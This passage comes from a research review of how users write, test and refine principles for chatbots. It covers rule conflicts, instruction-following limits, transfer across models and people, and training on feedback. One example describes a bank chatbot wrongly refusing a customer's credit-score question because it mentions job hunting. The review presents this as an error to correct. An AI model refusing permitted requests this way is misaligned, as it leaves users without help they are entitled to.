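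| Task | Comments (texts) | Comments by | No rubric | First rubric | Refined rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals | 192 (12) | One reviewer | 3.00 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Essays | 552 (500) | People | 7.98 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
| Medical chats | 341 (50) | A model | 6.62 | 6.72 | 7.31 |
| Six expert writing tasks, averaged | 1,889 (550) | A model | 1.41 | 3.91 | 4.15 |

Across all nine tasks, the average score rose from 2.90 without a rubric to 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 after refinement. Most of the gain therefore came from pooling the comments, and ten rounds of revision added about a quarter of a point. The average was 3.97 when the model received three similar past comments instead of a rubric.

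The gains were much smaller with real comments. A human reviewer may not have a list of criteria to recover, unlike a model that was given one to write comments from. The result for research proposals is also uncertain because the test covered only 43 comments on three proposals and scores varied between runs by more than the rubric's gain over the first version.

In one low-scoring case, a student listed the computing power needed for large datasets as a limitation. The reviewer pointed out that only training the model, not using it, required that much power, and asked whether this was actually an advantage. The generated comment praised the student for mentioning the constraint. The reviewer's point came from knowing the subject, so no rubric about how to review proposals would supply it.

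For the six expert tasks, a judge also compared the learned rubrics with the lists of criteria behind the comments. Refinement raised recall (how much of the original list the rubric covered) from 8.07 to 9.24 out of 10. Precision (how well it avoided extra concerns) fell slightly, from 7.99 to 7.80, but dropped by more than a point in cybersecurity. When a model used the refined rubrics to revise deliberately poor drafts, the drafts met an average of 4.30 more of the original criteria after three rounds, compared with 3.41 more without a rubric. The rubric made no difference in education.

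The research-proposal rubric grew from five criteria to nine during refinement, and some of the new criteria have faults the prompts warned against. The prompt for the first rubric forbids generic criteria such as "clarity issues", yet one new criterion covers any wording that is unclear, ambiguous, redundant or ungrammatical. Another is to praise well-formulated limitations, helpful footnotes and good descriptions of target groups, which looks like a list of things the reviewer happened to like. Even after refinement, the citation criterion still includes an example from the first rubric in which the reviewer was actually complaining that the student had wandered off topic.

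The method also needs far more feedback than the handful of comments a ConstitutionMaker user gives in one session. The smallest task, in materials science, had 64 training comments, and refinement didn't improve its score.

Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that they always told the model which passages to comment on. The model had to choose the right concern but never decide whether a passage needed a comment. A criterion that would wrongly prompt comments on half the sentences in a proposal could still score well if it led to the right comments on the passages the reviewer had marked. Catching that error would require testing the model on passages the reviewer had read but not commented on, much like the near-scope requests in C3PO.

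## What happens when principles accumulate and conflict

A well-worded principle can still fail because of the other principles on the list. Two principles contradict each other if no reply can satisfy both. Principles can also interfere with each other, so that the model drops some even though a good reply could satisfy them all. And a model can misapply a conditional principle by following it in a situation it wasn't written for. Users may not be able to tell these problems apart, since each one looks like a bad reply. But they need different fixes, because removing a contradiction won't help a model that can't reliably follow a long list.

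### Ten recommendations, then one

One participant in the ConstitutionMaker study, using the plain version of the tool, asked VacationBot for dog-friendly hotels in the San Francisco Bay Area and got three. He wanted more, so he wrote "Provide >= 10 recommendations." Later he asked the bot which place it recommended from a list with prices, and it listed the good points of all of them. He wanted a single choice, so he wrote "If I ask for a recommendation, give *1* recommendation only." Petridis and colleagues report that the bot then alternated between the two rules.

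Each rule made sense when the participant wrote it. Petridis and colleagues attribute such conflicts to people switching between chatting with the bot as a traveller and writing rules as its designer. Travellers want plenty of options while they are browsing, but a decision when they are ready to book. The participant knew whether he was browsing or booking, so he didn't think to specify it in the rules. His phrase "If I ask" also reads as if he were the bot's only user.

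The condition in the one-recommendation rule doesn't separate the two situations, because someone who asks for hotels is also asking for recommendations. A rule that named the stage of the conversation would resolve the conflict by having the bot list at least ten places while the user is looking for options and pick one when the user asks it to choose. Conflicts arose with both versions of the tool, so having a model word the rules didn't prevent them.

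Newer models seem more consistent about which rule they drop. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 444 writing tasks with constraints that could not all be met. Some tasks banned a letter but required words that contained it. The models included the required words 73% to 100% of the time and obeyed the letter ban at most 7% of the time. When a task banned digits but required numbers or equations, the models mostly obeyed the ban and left the numbers out.

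These constraints apply to letters and digits rather than behaviour, so they don't show which of the VacationBot rules a current model would follow. A bot that always drops the same rule is easier to diagnose than one that varies which rule it drops, but the dropped rule has no effect.

*ConInstruct* (2025), a benchmark for conflicting instructions, points out that if a model answers without mentioning a conflict, the user may not realise that the instructions clash or that the reply breaks one of them. Its opening example shows GPT-4o failing to mention a conflict. For a chatbot with principles, the person who needs the warning is usually the designer, and the warning would only confuse a traveller looking for a hotel. So it makes more sense to check for conflicts when someone adds a principle than to have the chatbot report them in conversation.

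### What went wrong in the Roleplay-doh pilot

Contradictions are fairly easy to spot by reading the principles, but interference and misapplied conditions usually show up only when the chatbot is in conversation, as they did in a 2024 pilot of Roleplay-doh, the tool counsellors used to build AI patients.

Six counsellors from an online peer-support platform used an early version to create patients played by GPT-4. Louie and colleagues then chose four of these patients, and four of the researchers talked with each one. The researchers rated all 276 of the patients' replies for how well they followed the counsellors' rules and suited the conversation. They found 55 replies (20%) only moderately satisfying or worse, and identified three causes.

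GPT-4 sometimes failed to satisfy several rules at once, either because there were many rules or because individual rules had many parts. Even a short list can be difficult to satisfy. One counsellor wrote only four rules for a chatbot playing a lonely patient. In two of them, the counsellor asked for short, incomplete sentences and only one to three sentences per reply. In the other two, the counsellor asked for more specific details and for additional context or examples. A reply could satisfy all four rules, but it would have very little room for the details.

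The number of rules can also understate how much a model has to do. A single rule for another patient covered sentence length, ellipses, complete thoughts, figurative language and text-message abbreviations.

GPT-4 also misapplied the conditions in its rules. When it played a patient who was supposed to respond hesitantly to encouraging words, it sometimes hesitated even though nobody had offered any. Models still made this kind of mistake in Lu and colleagues' tests in late 2026.

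The remaining cause was awkwardness, such as a patient saying "Hi" in the middle of a conversation. This broke none of the counsellors' rules, and few people would think to write a rule against it. Louie and colleagues don't say how many of the 55 poor replies each cause accounted for.

### Checking each reply against the rules

Louie and colleagues left the counsellors' rules as they were and added a check on every reply. After GPT-4 has drafted a reply, two further prompts take it through four steps:

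1. The model rewrites the rules as yes/no questions, worded so that a good reply gets a "yes". It splits a rule with several parts into separate questions. For example, a rule to use short sentences and avoid words like "anxious" becomes one question about sentences and another about vocabulary. A conditional rule becomes a question that includes the condition, such as whether the therapist gave any advice and, if so, whether the patient was open to it.
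2. The model adds up to four questions of its own. Two can cover general qualities such as relevance, and two can cover faults in the particular reply, such as ignoring something the therapist asked. The prompt tells the model not to assume anything about how a patient should behave. A question about whether the patient seems grateful, for example, might undo the counsellor's work.
3. The model answers each question with "yes", "no" or "N/A", which means that the question doesn't apply to the situation.
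4. If any answer is "no", the model writes a new reply. The prompt says that the new reply may differ a lot from the draft, because in development the model had tended to produce something very similar.

The team divided these steps between two prompts because longer inputs could make the model's answers less reliable.

The "N/A" option only partly fixes the problem of misapplied conditions. It stops the model from rewriting a good reply to fit a rule that doesn't apply. But if the patient has already hesitated at encouragement that nobody gave, the question about encouragement gets an "N/A", and only the added questions about the conversation could catch the mistake. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) similarly instructs a model judge to consider whether a rule is relevant to the request before counting it as broken.

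The check can't resolve a contradiction either. With the two VacationBot rules, a request for a recommendation would produce at least one "no" whatever the bot said, and rewriting the response could only exchange one broken rule for the other. If two questions never both got a "yes", that would be a useful warning to the designer that the rules conflict, but Roleplay-doh doesn't use the answers this way.

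To test the check, Louie and colleagues took 40 turns from their later user study that contained one of the three kinds of error. GPT-4 replied to each turn with and without the check, and counselling experts ranked the replies, with each result decided by a majority vote of three experts. The team then repeated the test with 50 random turns.

| Replies with the check, compared with plain GPT-4 | 40 turns chosen for their errors | 50 random turns |
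|---|---|---|
| Followed the rules better / worse | 35% / 5% | 14% / 4% |
| Fitted the patient and conversation better / worse | 35% / 10% | 15% / 2% |
| Better / worse overall | 30% / 15% | 18% / 4% |
| Awkward replies without / with the check | 15% / 2.5% | 0% / 0% |

The paper's abstract reports 30% improvements, but that figure comes from the turns chosen for their errors. The 50 random turns are a better guide to ordinary use, and in 34 of them every version of the system gave identical replies. The check made about nine replies better overall and two worse, but it usually made no difference. All these counts are small. For example, the fall in awkward replies from 15% to 2.5% represents a change from six replies to one.

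The team also tested simpler versions on the error cases. One used a single prompt to have the model check the draft against the rules and rewrite it, without turning the rules into questions. It mostly tied with plain GPT-4, so a general request to check the rules doesn't seem to be enough. Another left out the questions the model adds itself, and its replies were awkward as often as plain GPT-4's.

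Following the rules more closely didn't always make a reply better. One expert noted that a reply ranked third for following the rules felt the most realistic. This may be why the check lost 15% of the overall comparisons but only 5% of those on rule-following. A list of principles doesn't fully describe what its writer wants, so a model that enforces it strictly can lose qualities the writer never listed.

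It isn't clear how much a current model would gain from such a check. When Vasileva asked models to review and revise their own answers, the share of answers that met every constraint rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, by 3.7 for GPT-5.5 and not at all for Claude Opus 4.7. But her method resembled the single-prompt version that did poorly in 2024, so breaking the rules into questions might still help.

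A model that checks rules can also be too lenient. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of dozens of studies of instruction following, cites one in which a model judge found that 65.7% of replies followed all ten instructions. A check by ordinary code found that 21.3% did.

### How many rules current models can follow

Some arithmetic shows why long lists are hard. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model follows each rule 97% of the time and that its failures are independent. The chance that it follows all 20 rules on a list is then

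0.97<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.54

so nearly half of its replies would break at least one. With 40 rules, only about 30% of replies would be fully correct. To get 20 rules right in 90% of replies, the model would have to follow each rule about 99.5% of the time.

Vasileva's results suggest that it is reasonable to assume constraints fail independently. Her 36 types of constraint included word counts, forbidden letters and sentences in alphabetical order, all of which code can check. For each pair, she measured how strongly their failures were correlated, on a scale where 0 means the failures are unrelated and 1 means the two constraints always fail together. The average was 0.067. The strongest links had mechanical causes. For instance, a reply with the wrong number of sentences breaks every constraint that depends on that number.

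However, multiplying success rates averaged across models can be very misleading. With eight constraints, the 15 models met each one about 41% of the time on average. Multiplying eight such rates gives less than 0.1%, but 5.7% of replies met all eight. The strongest models and easiest combinations presumably account for most of those successes.

Contrary to another assumption in the 97% example, longer lists made each rule harder to follow in Vasileva's tests. The average success rate for a single constraint fell from about 72% when it was the only one to 41% when there were eight. No particular pair of rules is responsible for this kind of interference.

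Many principles are conditional, though, so only a few may apply to a given reply. If five of the 20 rules apply and the model correctly ignores the rest, it has an 86% chance of following all five. If failures were independent, ten such replies in a row would all be correct only 22% of the time. But a model that misreads a rule will probably misread it again, so the failures would be concentrated in fewer conversations.

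Some rules are also much harder to follow than others. According to *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o included required keywords 98% of the time but wrote the specified number of sentences only 73% of the time. A model can't follow a whole list of rules more often than it follows the hardest one.

Tests of how well models follow long lists of instructions have produced very different results. The 2025 paper *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. At 500, the best model included only 68% of them. A year later, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, by the monitoring company Arize, repeated the test with newer models and had to make it much harder. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Claude Opus 4.7 included about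 half at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro left out nearly half at 2,000.

GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models in Vasileva's tests, but once it had seven constraints to follow, it met all of them in fewer than half of its replies. Twelve of the other models fell below half with three constraints or fewer.

Scoring is part of the explanation. Arize counted the share of words included, and a report with 99% of 5,000 words still leaves out about 50. Vasileva also counted the replies that got everything right. The kind of instruction also matters. A model only has to include a required word once, but it has to track an exact word count or a pattern of sentence lengths throughout the reply. In Vasileva's tests, compliance with constraints like these last two fell fastest as others were added, while compliance with requirements to include or avoid a given word declined little.

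A chatbot can satisfy some principles in one sentence, such as "Introduce yourself at the start of the conversation," while others, such as the role-playing game rule about putting obstacles in the player's way, take several turns. Arize's result is encouraging for the one-sentence principles but provides little evidence about those that take several turns.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested lists of 10 to 160 rules about things like word counts, required words and exact opening text. With 80 rules, none of the five models, which included Claude Sonnet 5, produced a reply that followed them all. A model can follow most of the rules and still fail this test, since one that independently followed each rule 95% of the time would follow all 80 in fewer than 2% of replies. Presenting the rules as plain text, prose, a table or a bulleted list made little difference. With 160 rules,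 moving the list from the user's message to the system prompt helped two models and hurt two others.

A chatbot is more likely to have 80 rules after months of corrections than after one session with ConstitutionMaker or Roleplay-doh. Neither tool's user study followed people long enough to show how their lists of principles grew.

Models also follow constraints less accurately as a conversation goes on. Kutomanov describes a 2026 benchmark, SEQUOR, that takes constraints from real conversations and tests whether models keep following them for 50 turns. Accuracy fell by more than 11% over the conversation with one constraint and by more than 38% with several. When users introduced the constraints one after another, it fell by more than 40%. These conversations are closer to how people use a chatbot than a single business report is. A tool that sends its whole list of principles with every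 turn may do better, since the model doesn't have to find the rules in earlier messages.

Petridis and colleagues warned that a model might stop following older principles as the list grew. Later tests don't support such a simple pattern. Vasileva shuffled the order of up to 12 constraints and found that position made almost no difference. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, lists of words to replace in a meaningless text. The model followed the first eight rules on a list about equally well, but it followed rules far down a long list less reliably. If a tool adds each new principle at the end of a long list, the model would follow the newest ones least reliably.

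Researchers also disagree about whether particular pairs of rules interfere. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) tests a model on each pair of instructions from a longer list and counts how often the model breaks at least one. The paper concludes that "soft conflicts" between instructions contribute to poor performance on long lists, although it accepts that the number of instructions matters too. However, this count will also be high if either instruction is hard to follow on its own.

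Vasileva found little sign of such conflicts, but she had already excluded combinations that couldn't be met together, and her constraints rarely concern what a reply is about. The lonely patient's rules about brevity and detail seem much more likely to interfere with each other. If a list is too long, deleting almost any rule should help, but if two of its rules interfere, one of them has to change.

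### Managing a long list

Petridis and colleagues suggested, but didn't build, a feature in which a model compares every pair of principles and proposes a solution when two conflict. They thought such checks would be crucial when several people write the principles for one chatbot. A list of n principles has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 principles have 45 pairs and 40 have 780. Checking each principle as someone adds it spreads out the work, since the fortieth needs only 39 comparisons.

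Checking rules two at a time can miss conflicts among three or more. For example, a chatbot's rules might require it to give ten recommendations, limit responses to 20 words, and explain why each recommendation suits the user. The bot can follow any two of these rules by naming ten places in 20 words, explaining one recommendation in 20 words, or explaining ten at length, but it can't follow all three.

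Vasileva's figures suggest that conflicts between two rules may be much more common, at least for formal constraints. Her software discarded about 32% of random combinations of four constraints because they were incompatible, and about 98% of combinations of 12. Those rates are close to what we would expect if roughly 6% of pairs clashed and conflicts requiring three or more constraints added little. Rules for a travel bot probably clash less often than rules about letters and sentence counts. Even so, the number of pairs grows much faster than the list, so a list four times as long could easily contain more than ten times as many contradictions.

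Once a tool has found a conflict, one option is to state in the list which rule takes precedence. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) uses precedence in its instructions for a model judge, which goes through the rules one at a time, lists those that other rules override in the situation, and bases its verdict on the rest. Separate "meta-rules" can also set priorities among the ordinary rules. A meta-rule that puts specific rules ahead of general ones would only partly resolve the VacationBot conflict, because the one-recommendation rule would override the ten-recommendation rule whenever the user asked for a recommendation, even if they wanted a long list of hotels. Precedence makes the bot predictable, but it can't add a condition that the writer left out.

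Another option is to merge rules. *ZORO* (2026), a tool for managing the rules of a coding agent, lets users combine near-duplicates, such as a rule to import buttons from the project's design system and another to avoid importing them from external libraries. ZORO also scores how narrowly each rule applies, which could help users spot rules that are too specific. PAIR's library revises existing principles to try to prevent duplicates.

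Merging duplicate rules is clearly useful, but merging rules that only share a topic shortens the list without reducing what the model has to do. A merged rule with five parts is also the sort of rule GPT-4 had trouble with in the Roleplay-doh pilot, and Louie and colleagues' check began by splitting such rules up. A sensible tool might show people a short merged list and give a model separate questions to check.

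If the rules are compatible but the model drops some, repeating them can help. Kutomanov's review cites a 2024 experiment in which users added formatting requirements over a conversation of up to 20 turns. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22.3 percentage points for three models. Some failures evidently came from losing track of earlier requirements rather than being unable to meet them. A 2026 study in the same review found that a reminder at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%.

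A model that breaks a rule once is likely to break it again on the same task, so retrying helps less than one might expect. Vasileva had three models write five answers to each task and counted a success if any answer met all the constraints. Success rates rose by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, whereas independent attempts would have raised them by more than 50. Asking models to plan before writing didn't help.

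A tool can also show the model only the rules relevant to the current turn. This shortens the list and should reduce misapplied conditions. The best evidence for this approach is CIPHER's success with simulated users. But a search can miss the rule that matters, as Li and colleagues found with two stored complaints. It would be safer to keep a rule that must never fail, such as a warning about allergies, in every prompt.

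Petridis and colleagues also proposed organising principles as a state diagram, which shows the stages a conversation can go through and what moves it from one to the next. One of their participants had imagined drawing the "forks in the road" because her principles concerned different parts of the conversation and she found it hard to see from a list how they related to each other.

A diagram for VacationBot might have one stage for learning what the traveller wants, one for offering options and one for choosing between them. The participant with the hotel rules would have had to place each rule in a stage, and the contradiction would probably never have arisen. Petridis and colleagues didn't build the diagram, and real conversations would be hard to fit into it because travellers change their minds, ask about visas halfway through choosing a hotel, and go back to browsing. The model would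 have to recognise each of these moves, and if it picked the wrong stage, it would apply all of that stage's rules at the wrong time.

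## Whether the principles work in other conversations, on other models and for other people

A designer usually writes principles while talking to one model in one conversation, and judges the results by their own taste. But the chatbot will talk to other people about other topics, and its maker will probably move it to a newer model soon. Transfer is how well a principle works outside the setting it came from. A principle can transfer to other models but not to other people, since a rule that any model can follow may still suit only the person who wrote it.

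### New conversations

People using ConstitutionMaker could test a principle by rewinding the conversation and reading the new replies. This is a weak test because the bot faces the same exchange that produced the principle. The over-specific VacationBot principle about budgets would pass, and so would every broader principle that fits that exchange. The test also can't show whether a principle takes effect where it shouldn't, because the designer has already decided that it applies to that exchange.

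Restarting and playing a different traveller is a better test, but the designer has to make up the travellers. Petridis and colleagues didn't report scoring the finished bots on conversations the participants hadn't seen, so their study doesn't show whether the principles work in new conversations.

Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, built a tool that saves test cases while the user writes instructions. They had interviewed five people who develop products with language models, and found that these developers checked most prompt changes only by glancing at a few outputs. One team could do a proper human review about once a month.

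In their tool, a model generates inputs that the current prompt will probably handle badly. For example, a bank's chatbot might be meant to answer only financial questions. In one generated input, a customer asks how to manage a credit score while applying for jobs, and the bot refuses because the question mentions employment. The user marks the refusal as incorrect and either types a rationale or chooses one of two suggestions. The rationale might be that the bot should answer questions about credit scores regardless of the customer's other circumstances. The tool then generates three similar inputs, and the user labels the bot's answers to those too. If the bot handles some of them correctly, the user can make the rationale more specific.

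A model next suggests a change to the prompt, and the tool reruns every saved case and shows the old and new answers side by side. A model judge provisionally marks each new answer, using the user's earlier labels as examples, and the user can overrule it. Unlike rewinding, rerunning the saved cases can reveal that a new rule has broken something that used to work.

The three similar inputs are less useful for finding where a rule should stop. The prompt that generates them requires the same trigger as the original, "without widening scope", so all three should fall inside the rule. A question about how to write a CV for a job at a bank would test the boundary better. The tool might still produce one when it next looks for difficult inputs, but this isn't guaranteed.

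Lee and Kahng tested the tool with 16 university students in South Korea who knew some machine learning. Each student wrote moderation instructions for a campus forum and a restaurant review site, using the tool for one and a plain version for the other, with up to ten minutes for each. The order varied between participants. The plain version let them add test comments by hand but didn't generate cases or suggest wording. After each task, participants labelled 20 real comments they hadn't seen before as acceptable or problematic, and the researchers checked whether a model following each participant's instructions gave the same labels.

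| | Full tool | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the participant's own labels (F1) | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Average number of test cases | 14.2 | 7.9 |
| Average length of the instructions, in words | 111 | 81 |
| Participants who stated an exception or limit | 13 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Participants who included a concrete example | 9 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Participants whose edits changed none of the 20 decisions | 0 of 16 | 4 of 16 |

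F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both false alarms and misses, and the difference here was statistically significant. The last row shows that a quarter of the participants revised their instructions in the plain version without changing any decision on the new comments. They might not have noticed, since a person who tries an edit on only one or two comments can't tell whether it is useless or just doesn't affect those comments.

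This is better evidence of transfer than anything in the ConstitutionMaker study, but participants labelled the 20 comments after using the tool, which may have changed their labels as well as their instructions. Such criteria drift could raise the score whether participants' standards became clearer or just moved towards the model's judgments.

The full tool also differed from the plain one in several ways at once. To separate the effects of these differences, Lee and Kahng simulated four moderators who followed fixed rules. One round of revision raised accuracy on the unseen comments from 40% to 50%, but only to 43% without the rationale and the similar inputs. Over eight rounds, accuracy levelled off at about 59%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing at random on these yes-or-no decisions. Moderating a comment is also a single decision, whereas many chatbot principles have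 to work over several turns.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), which infers principles from people's choices alone, gives a clearer idea of how much testing on other cases matters. The method starts with pairs of responses and a record of which one people preferred. A model looks at one pair at a time and suggests principles that would explain the choice. The method merges near-duplicates, then has a model apply each remaining principle to all the training pairs. It drops principles relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs, ranks the rest by correct predictions minus incorrect ones, and by default keeps the top five. A model judge then uses these five to predict people's choices.

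When Findeis and colleagues picked principles at random instead of testing them, the judge's agreement with the recorded choices fell from 66% to 41% on one set of unseen pairs. On a small artificial dataset, it fell from 87% to 52%, about the same as guessing. Many principles that plausibly explained one choice were therefore useless for predicting others. ConstitutionMaker also draws its principles from one exchange at a time, and it has no such test to filter them.

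### Other models

Findeis and colleagues also tested whether a constitution written by one model would work for another. They used AlpacaEval, a public dataset in which people chose the better of two answers to ordinary requests. Models already match most of these choices without a constitution, so adding one can't improve their predictions much. GPT-4o matched fewer choices with a constitution (68%) than without one (73%).

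The researchers therefore reversed all the choices, so that the answer people had rejected counted as preferred. They then gave two Anthropic models the constitution that had worked best for GPT-4o on the reversed training pairs.

| Judge | Agreement with no constitution | Agreement with GPT-4o's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 70% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 59% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 37% | 60% |

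The constitutions also worked on other models, but less well. GPT-4o's constitutions raised the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's average agreement only from 36% to 39%, evidently because that model couldn't follow principles that conflicted with its own preferences.

Reversed choices are an odd test, however. A judge that simply reversed its usual decisions would score about 72% with GPT-4o, so a constitution mainly has to convey that the worse answer wins. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few contrary principles may be enough to bring out an "opposite persona". The result is weaker evidence about whether a subtle preference would survive a change of model.

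These principles are also criteria for a judge, and no chatbot had to follow them in conversation. Neither the ConstitutionMaker study nor the Roleplay-doh study tested a finished set of users' principles on a different model. Models differ greatly in how many instructions they can follow at once, so a list that works on a strong model may be too long for a cheaper one. A newer model may also make some rules unnecessary, or follow literally a rule that the old model had applied loosely. With a saved set of test cases like Lee and Kahng's, the designer could check for these problems after switching models.

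### Other people

A principle can work as its author intended and still not suit anyone else. The Roleplay-doh study is a useful test of this because Louie and colleagues asked outside judges as well as the people who wrote the principles.

Before writing any principles, each of the 25 counsellors chatted for 10 minutes with an AI patient based only on their description of a real person. They rated both this patient and the version with their principles. Later, five counsellors read transcripts of the two versions in random order, without being told which had principles, and made 125 comparisons.

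| Rating out of 7 | Creators: description only | Change with principles | Judges: description only | Change with principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 5.24 | +0.80 | 5.32 | +0.31 |
| Like the past case (creators) or a typical case (judges) | 4.80 | +0.76 | 4.91 | +0.49 |
| As challenging as the real person (creators) or challenging for the counsellor (judges) | 4.52 | +1.00 | 2.13 | +0.22 |
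| Ready for use in training | 5.16 | +0.64 | 5.05 | +0.39 |
| Would recommend to novices | 5.76 | +0.52 | 5.03 | +0.38 |
| Stayed in role | 6.32 | +0.08 | 6.29 | +0.09 |

The creators' ratings rose significantly on every measure except staying in role, where both versions did well. The judges' ratings rose significantly on four of the six measures, so other people also thought the principles improved the patients. But the judges' ratings of authenticity rose less than half as much as the creators' did.

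Some of the creators' extra enthusiasm is probably bias. They knew which patient had their principles, had just spent half an hour improving it, and always met it second. They were also comparing it with a particular person they remembered. A rule that makes the patient more like that person may not improve it in the eyes of a judge who never met that person.

The judges also disagreed with each other about which version they preferred. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was between 0.05 and 0.23. They often noticed the same behaviour but valued it differently. In one case, two judges saw that the patient without principles resolved its problems too quickly, while the one with principles gave the counsellor room to ask questions. One of them still preferred the patient without principles because the other seemed formulaic and robotic,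 although its creator had said that it talked like an actual person.

The most surprising result is that the judges found the patients little challenge (2.13), although the creators had set out to reproduce difficult cases. The principles made no significant difference to this rating. For a tool meant to give novices practice with difficult people, this seems a more serious problem than the small size of the gain in authenticity. We also can't tell from the ratings whether practising with these patients makes anyone a better counsellor.

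The judging wasn't entirely independent, because all five judges had also taken part as creators. They presumably rated their own patients too, since 125 comparisons is what five people would make if each rated all 25 pairs. The transcripts also seem to come from the sessions where the creators wrote the principles. If so, the comparison shows how the principles looked to other people but not how they worked in new conversations.

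The principles show how much experts can differ. Counsellors told 14 of the patients to be concise and not share too much, and nine to express themselves in a more disorganised, conflicted way. Twelve patients had to seek solutions actively, while three had to just share their feelings and avoid seeking solutions. Merging all these rules into one constitution for "a realistic patient" would produce a contradictory list.

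None of these counsellors was necessarily wrong, since real patients vary. In the pilot, Louie and colleagues had asked for a realistic patient in an imagined situation, which confused the counsellors because they had met so many kinds of patient. The researchers then changed the task to recreating a person from memory. This made the rules easier to write, but also specific to one case. Louie and colleagues conclude that AI patients need different sets of principles rather than a single shared one.

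Preferences about ordinary chatbot answers can differ just as much. Earlier research had found that two groups of people, born in different regions, had unusual opinions of particular models. Findeis and colleagues took choices from both groups, wrote constitutions for each, and had GPT-4o use each group's constitutions to predict both groups' choices.

| Choices to predict | Own group's constitution | No constitution | Other group's constitution |
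|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (30 pairs) | 77% | 58% | 50% |
| Group B (80 pairs) | 61% | 57% | 38% |

Group A's constitutions favoured concise answers, while group B's often favoured more detailed descriptions. For both groups, using the other group's constitution gave worse results than using none. However, the researchers had chosen these groups and pairs because the preferences were unusual, and they tested each constitution on the choices it came from. The figures therefore exaggerate both how well a constitution fits its own group and how badly it would suit a typical stranger. A comparison of two individuals showed a similar pattern, but there were only 9 and 12 choices to predict, and each person's own constitution improved on the default by about one choice or less.

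A designer's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a public chatbot's principles suit its users. VacationBot's designer may love short replies, and a rule requiring them may work in every conversation and on every model, but half the travellers may still want more explanation.

### Training on a principle instead of prompting with it

So far, all the user-written principles have been put in prompts, where they are easy to change. Louie and colleagues preferred prompting for this reason while counsellors were still trying out rules. But the list takes up space in every prompt, and the model may not follow all of it. Petridis and colleagues suggested that principles could later supply data for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), as in Constitutional AI.

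Principles that work in a prompt may not work when a model is trained on them. Redgate, Bean and Mahdi (2024), in *Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback*, studied only the step before training, in which a model uses a constitution to improve its answers. They argued that the constitution has most of its effect at this step. One copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet played a doctor, another played a patient, and a third read their conversation and gave the doctor up to 100 words of feedback. The doctor then saw the same patient again with the feedback in its prompt.

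The critic used one of four constitutions. The longest was a detailed guide to communicating with patients, and another covered only empathy. A third described only the critic's role, which was to give feedback to a doctor, and the last gave no guidance on what to look for. The researchers recruited 215 people to compare the resulting conversations on six aspects of good communication.

The detailed guide did best at building a relationship, involving the patient in decisions and responding to emotions. It made no clear difference to gathering or providing information, and it did worse than the two minimal versions at making sure patients knew how to look after their health. The empathy constitution helped only with responding to emotions. Merely mentioning a doctor was no better than giving no guidance, on any of the six measures. People had no clear overall favourite, and many disliked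 long or gushing replies even when they rated them as more empathetic.

This study is less conclusive than its 215 raters make it look, because they all judged the same eight conversations, two per constitution. Their ratings show quite precisely which of the eight people preferred, but another run with the same constitution might have gone differently. The detailed guide also covered the same six aspects that the raters were asked about. Still, the results fit what happened with vague principles in ConstitutionMaker, and they suggest that a written rule can change a model's tone more easily than how well it handles information. Redgate and colleagues note that small improvements that don't show after one round of feedback might add up when a model is trained on many examples.

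Researchers have since trained models on several related kinds of feedback. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had people mark the passages they liked and disliked in a response and say why. A model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the versions before and after each rewrite served as the worse and better examples for training. This worked better than training on ordinary choices between two responses or on complete rewrites. The person's reasons guide the rewriting, much as a critique does in ConstitutionMaker, but they don't become a standing rule that someone can read later.

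In *Learning What to Keep*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide which parts of a comment should become rules. Someone correcting an email might ask for a friendlier tone and point out a wrong date, but only the tone should carry over to the next email. Their method, SkillGrain, splits feedback into single requirements and saves only those it predicts will apply to future requests. Part of the training reward is 2<sup>−n</sup>, where n is the number of one-off details in the saved rules, so each such detail halves that part.

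SkillGrain had the best average score with all three models tested on five writing tasks, two of which weren't used in training, but it beat the strongest alternative by only 1.1 to 1.6 points. Models that were prompted to split and sort the feedback in the same way, without training, didn't reliably do better than models that saved no rules. The models were small, with at most about four billion parameters, and another model wrote the feedback, so a larger model with real users might be able to sort the feedback from a prompt alone.

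None of these experiments compares a model trained on principles that users wrote with a tool like ConstitutionMaker to a model given the same principles in its prompt. The closest is Stephan and colleagues' test of C3PO, in which training reduced unwanted changes but also somewhat reduced adherence to the feedback. However, users didn't write the feedback in that test.

With little data, writing preferences down as principles may work better than training a model on them directly. On Findeis and colleagues' reversed choices, a small model fine-tuned on the training pairs correctly predicted 38% of the unseen choices, while GPT-4o, given a constitution generated from the same pairs, predicted 66%. With five times as many pairs, the small model predicted 50% and GPT-4o 61%. GPT-4o is a far more capable model, so the form of the feedback explains only part of the difference.

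Training also makes mistakes harder to undo. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied small models that worked on simulated tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. The models learned from whole attempts rather than principles, but the experiments show what can happen when a system keeps training on feedback that nobody checks.

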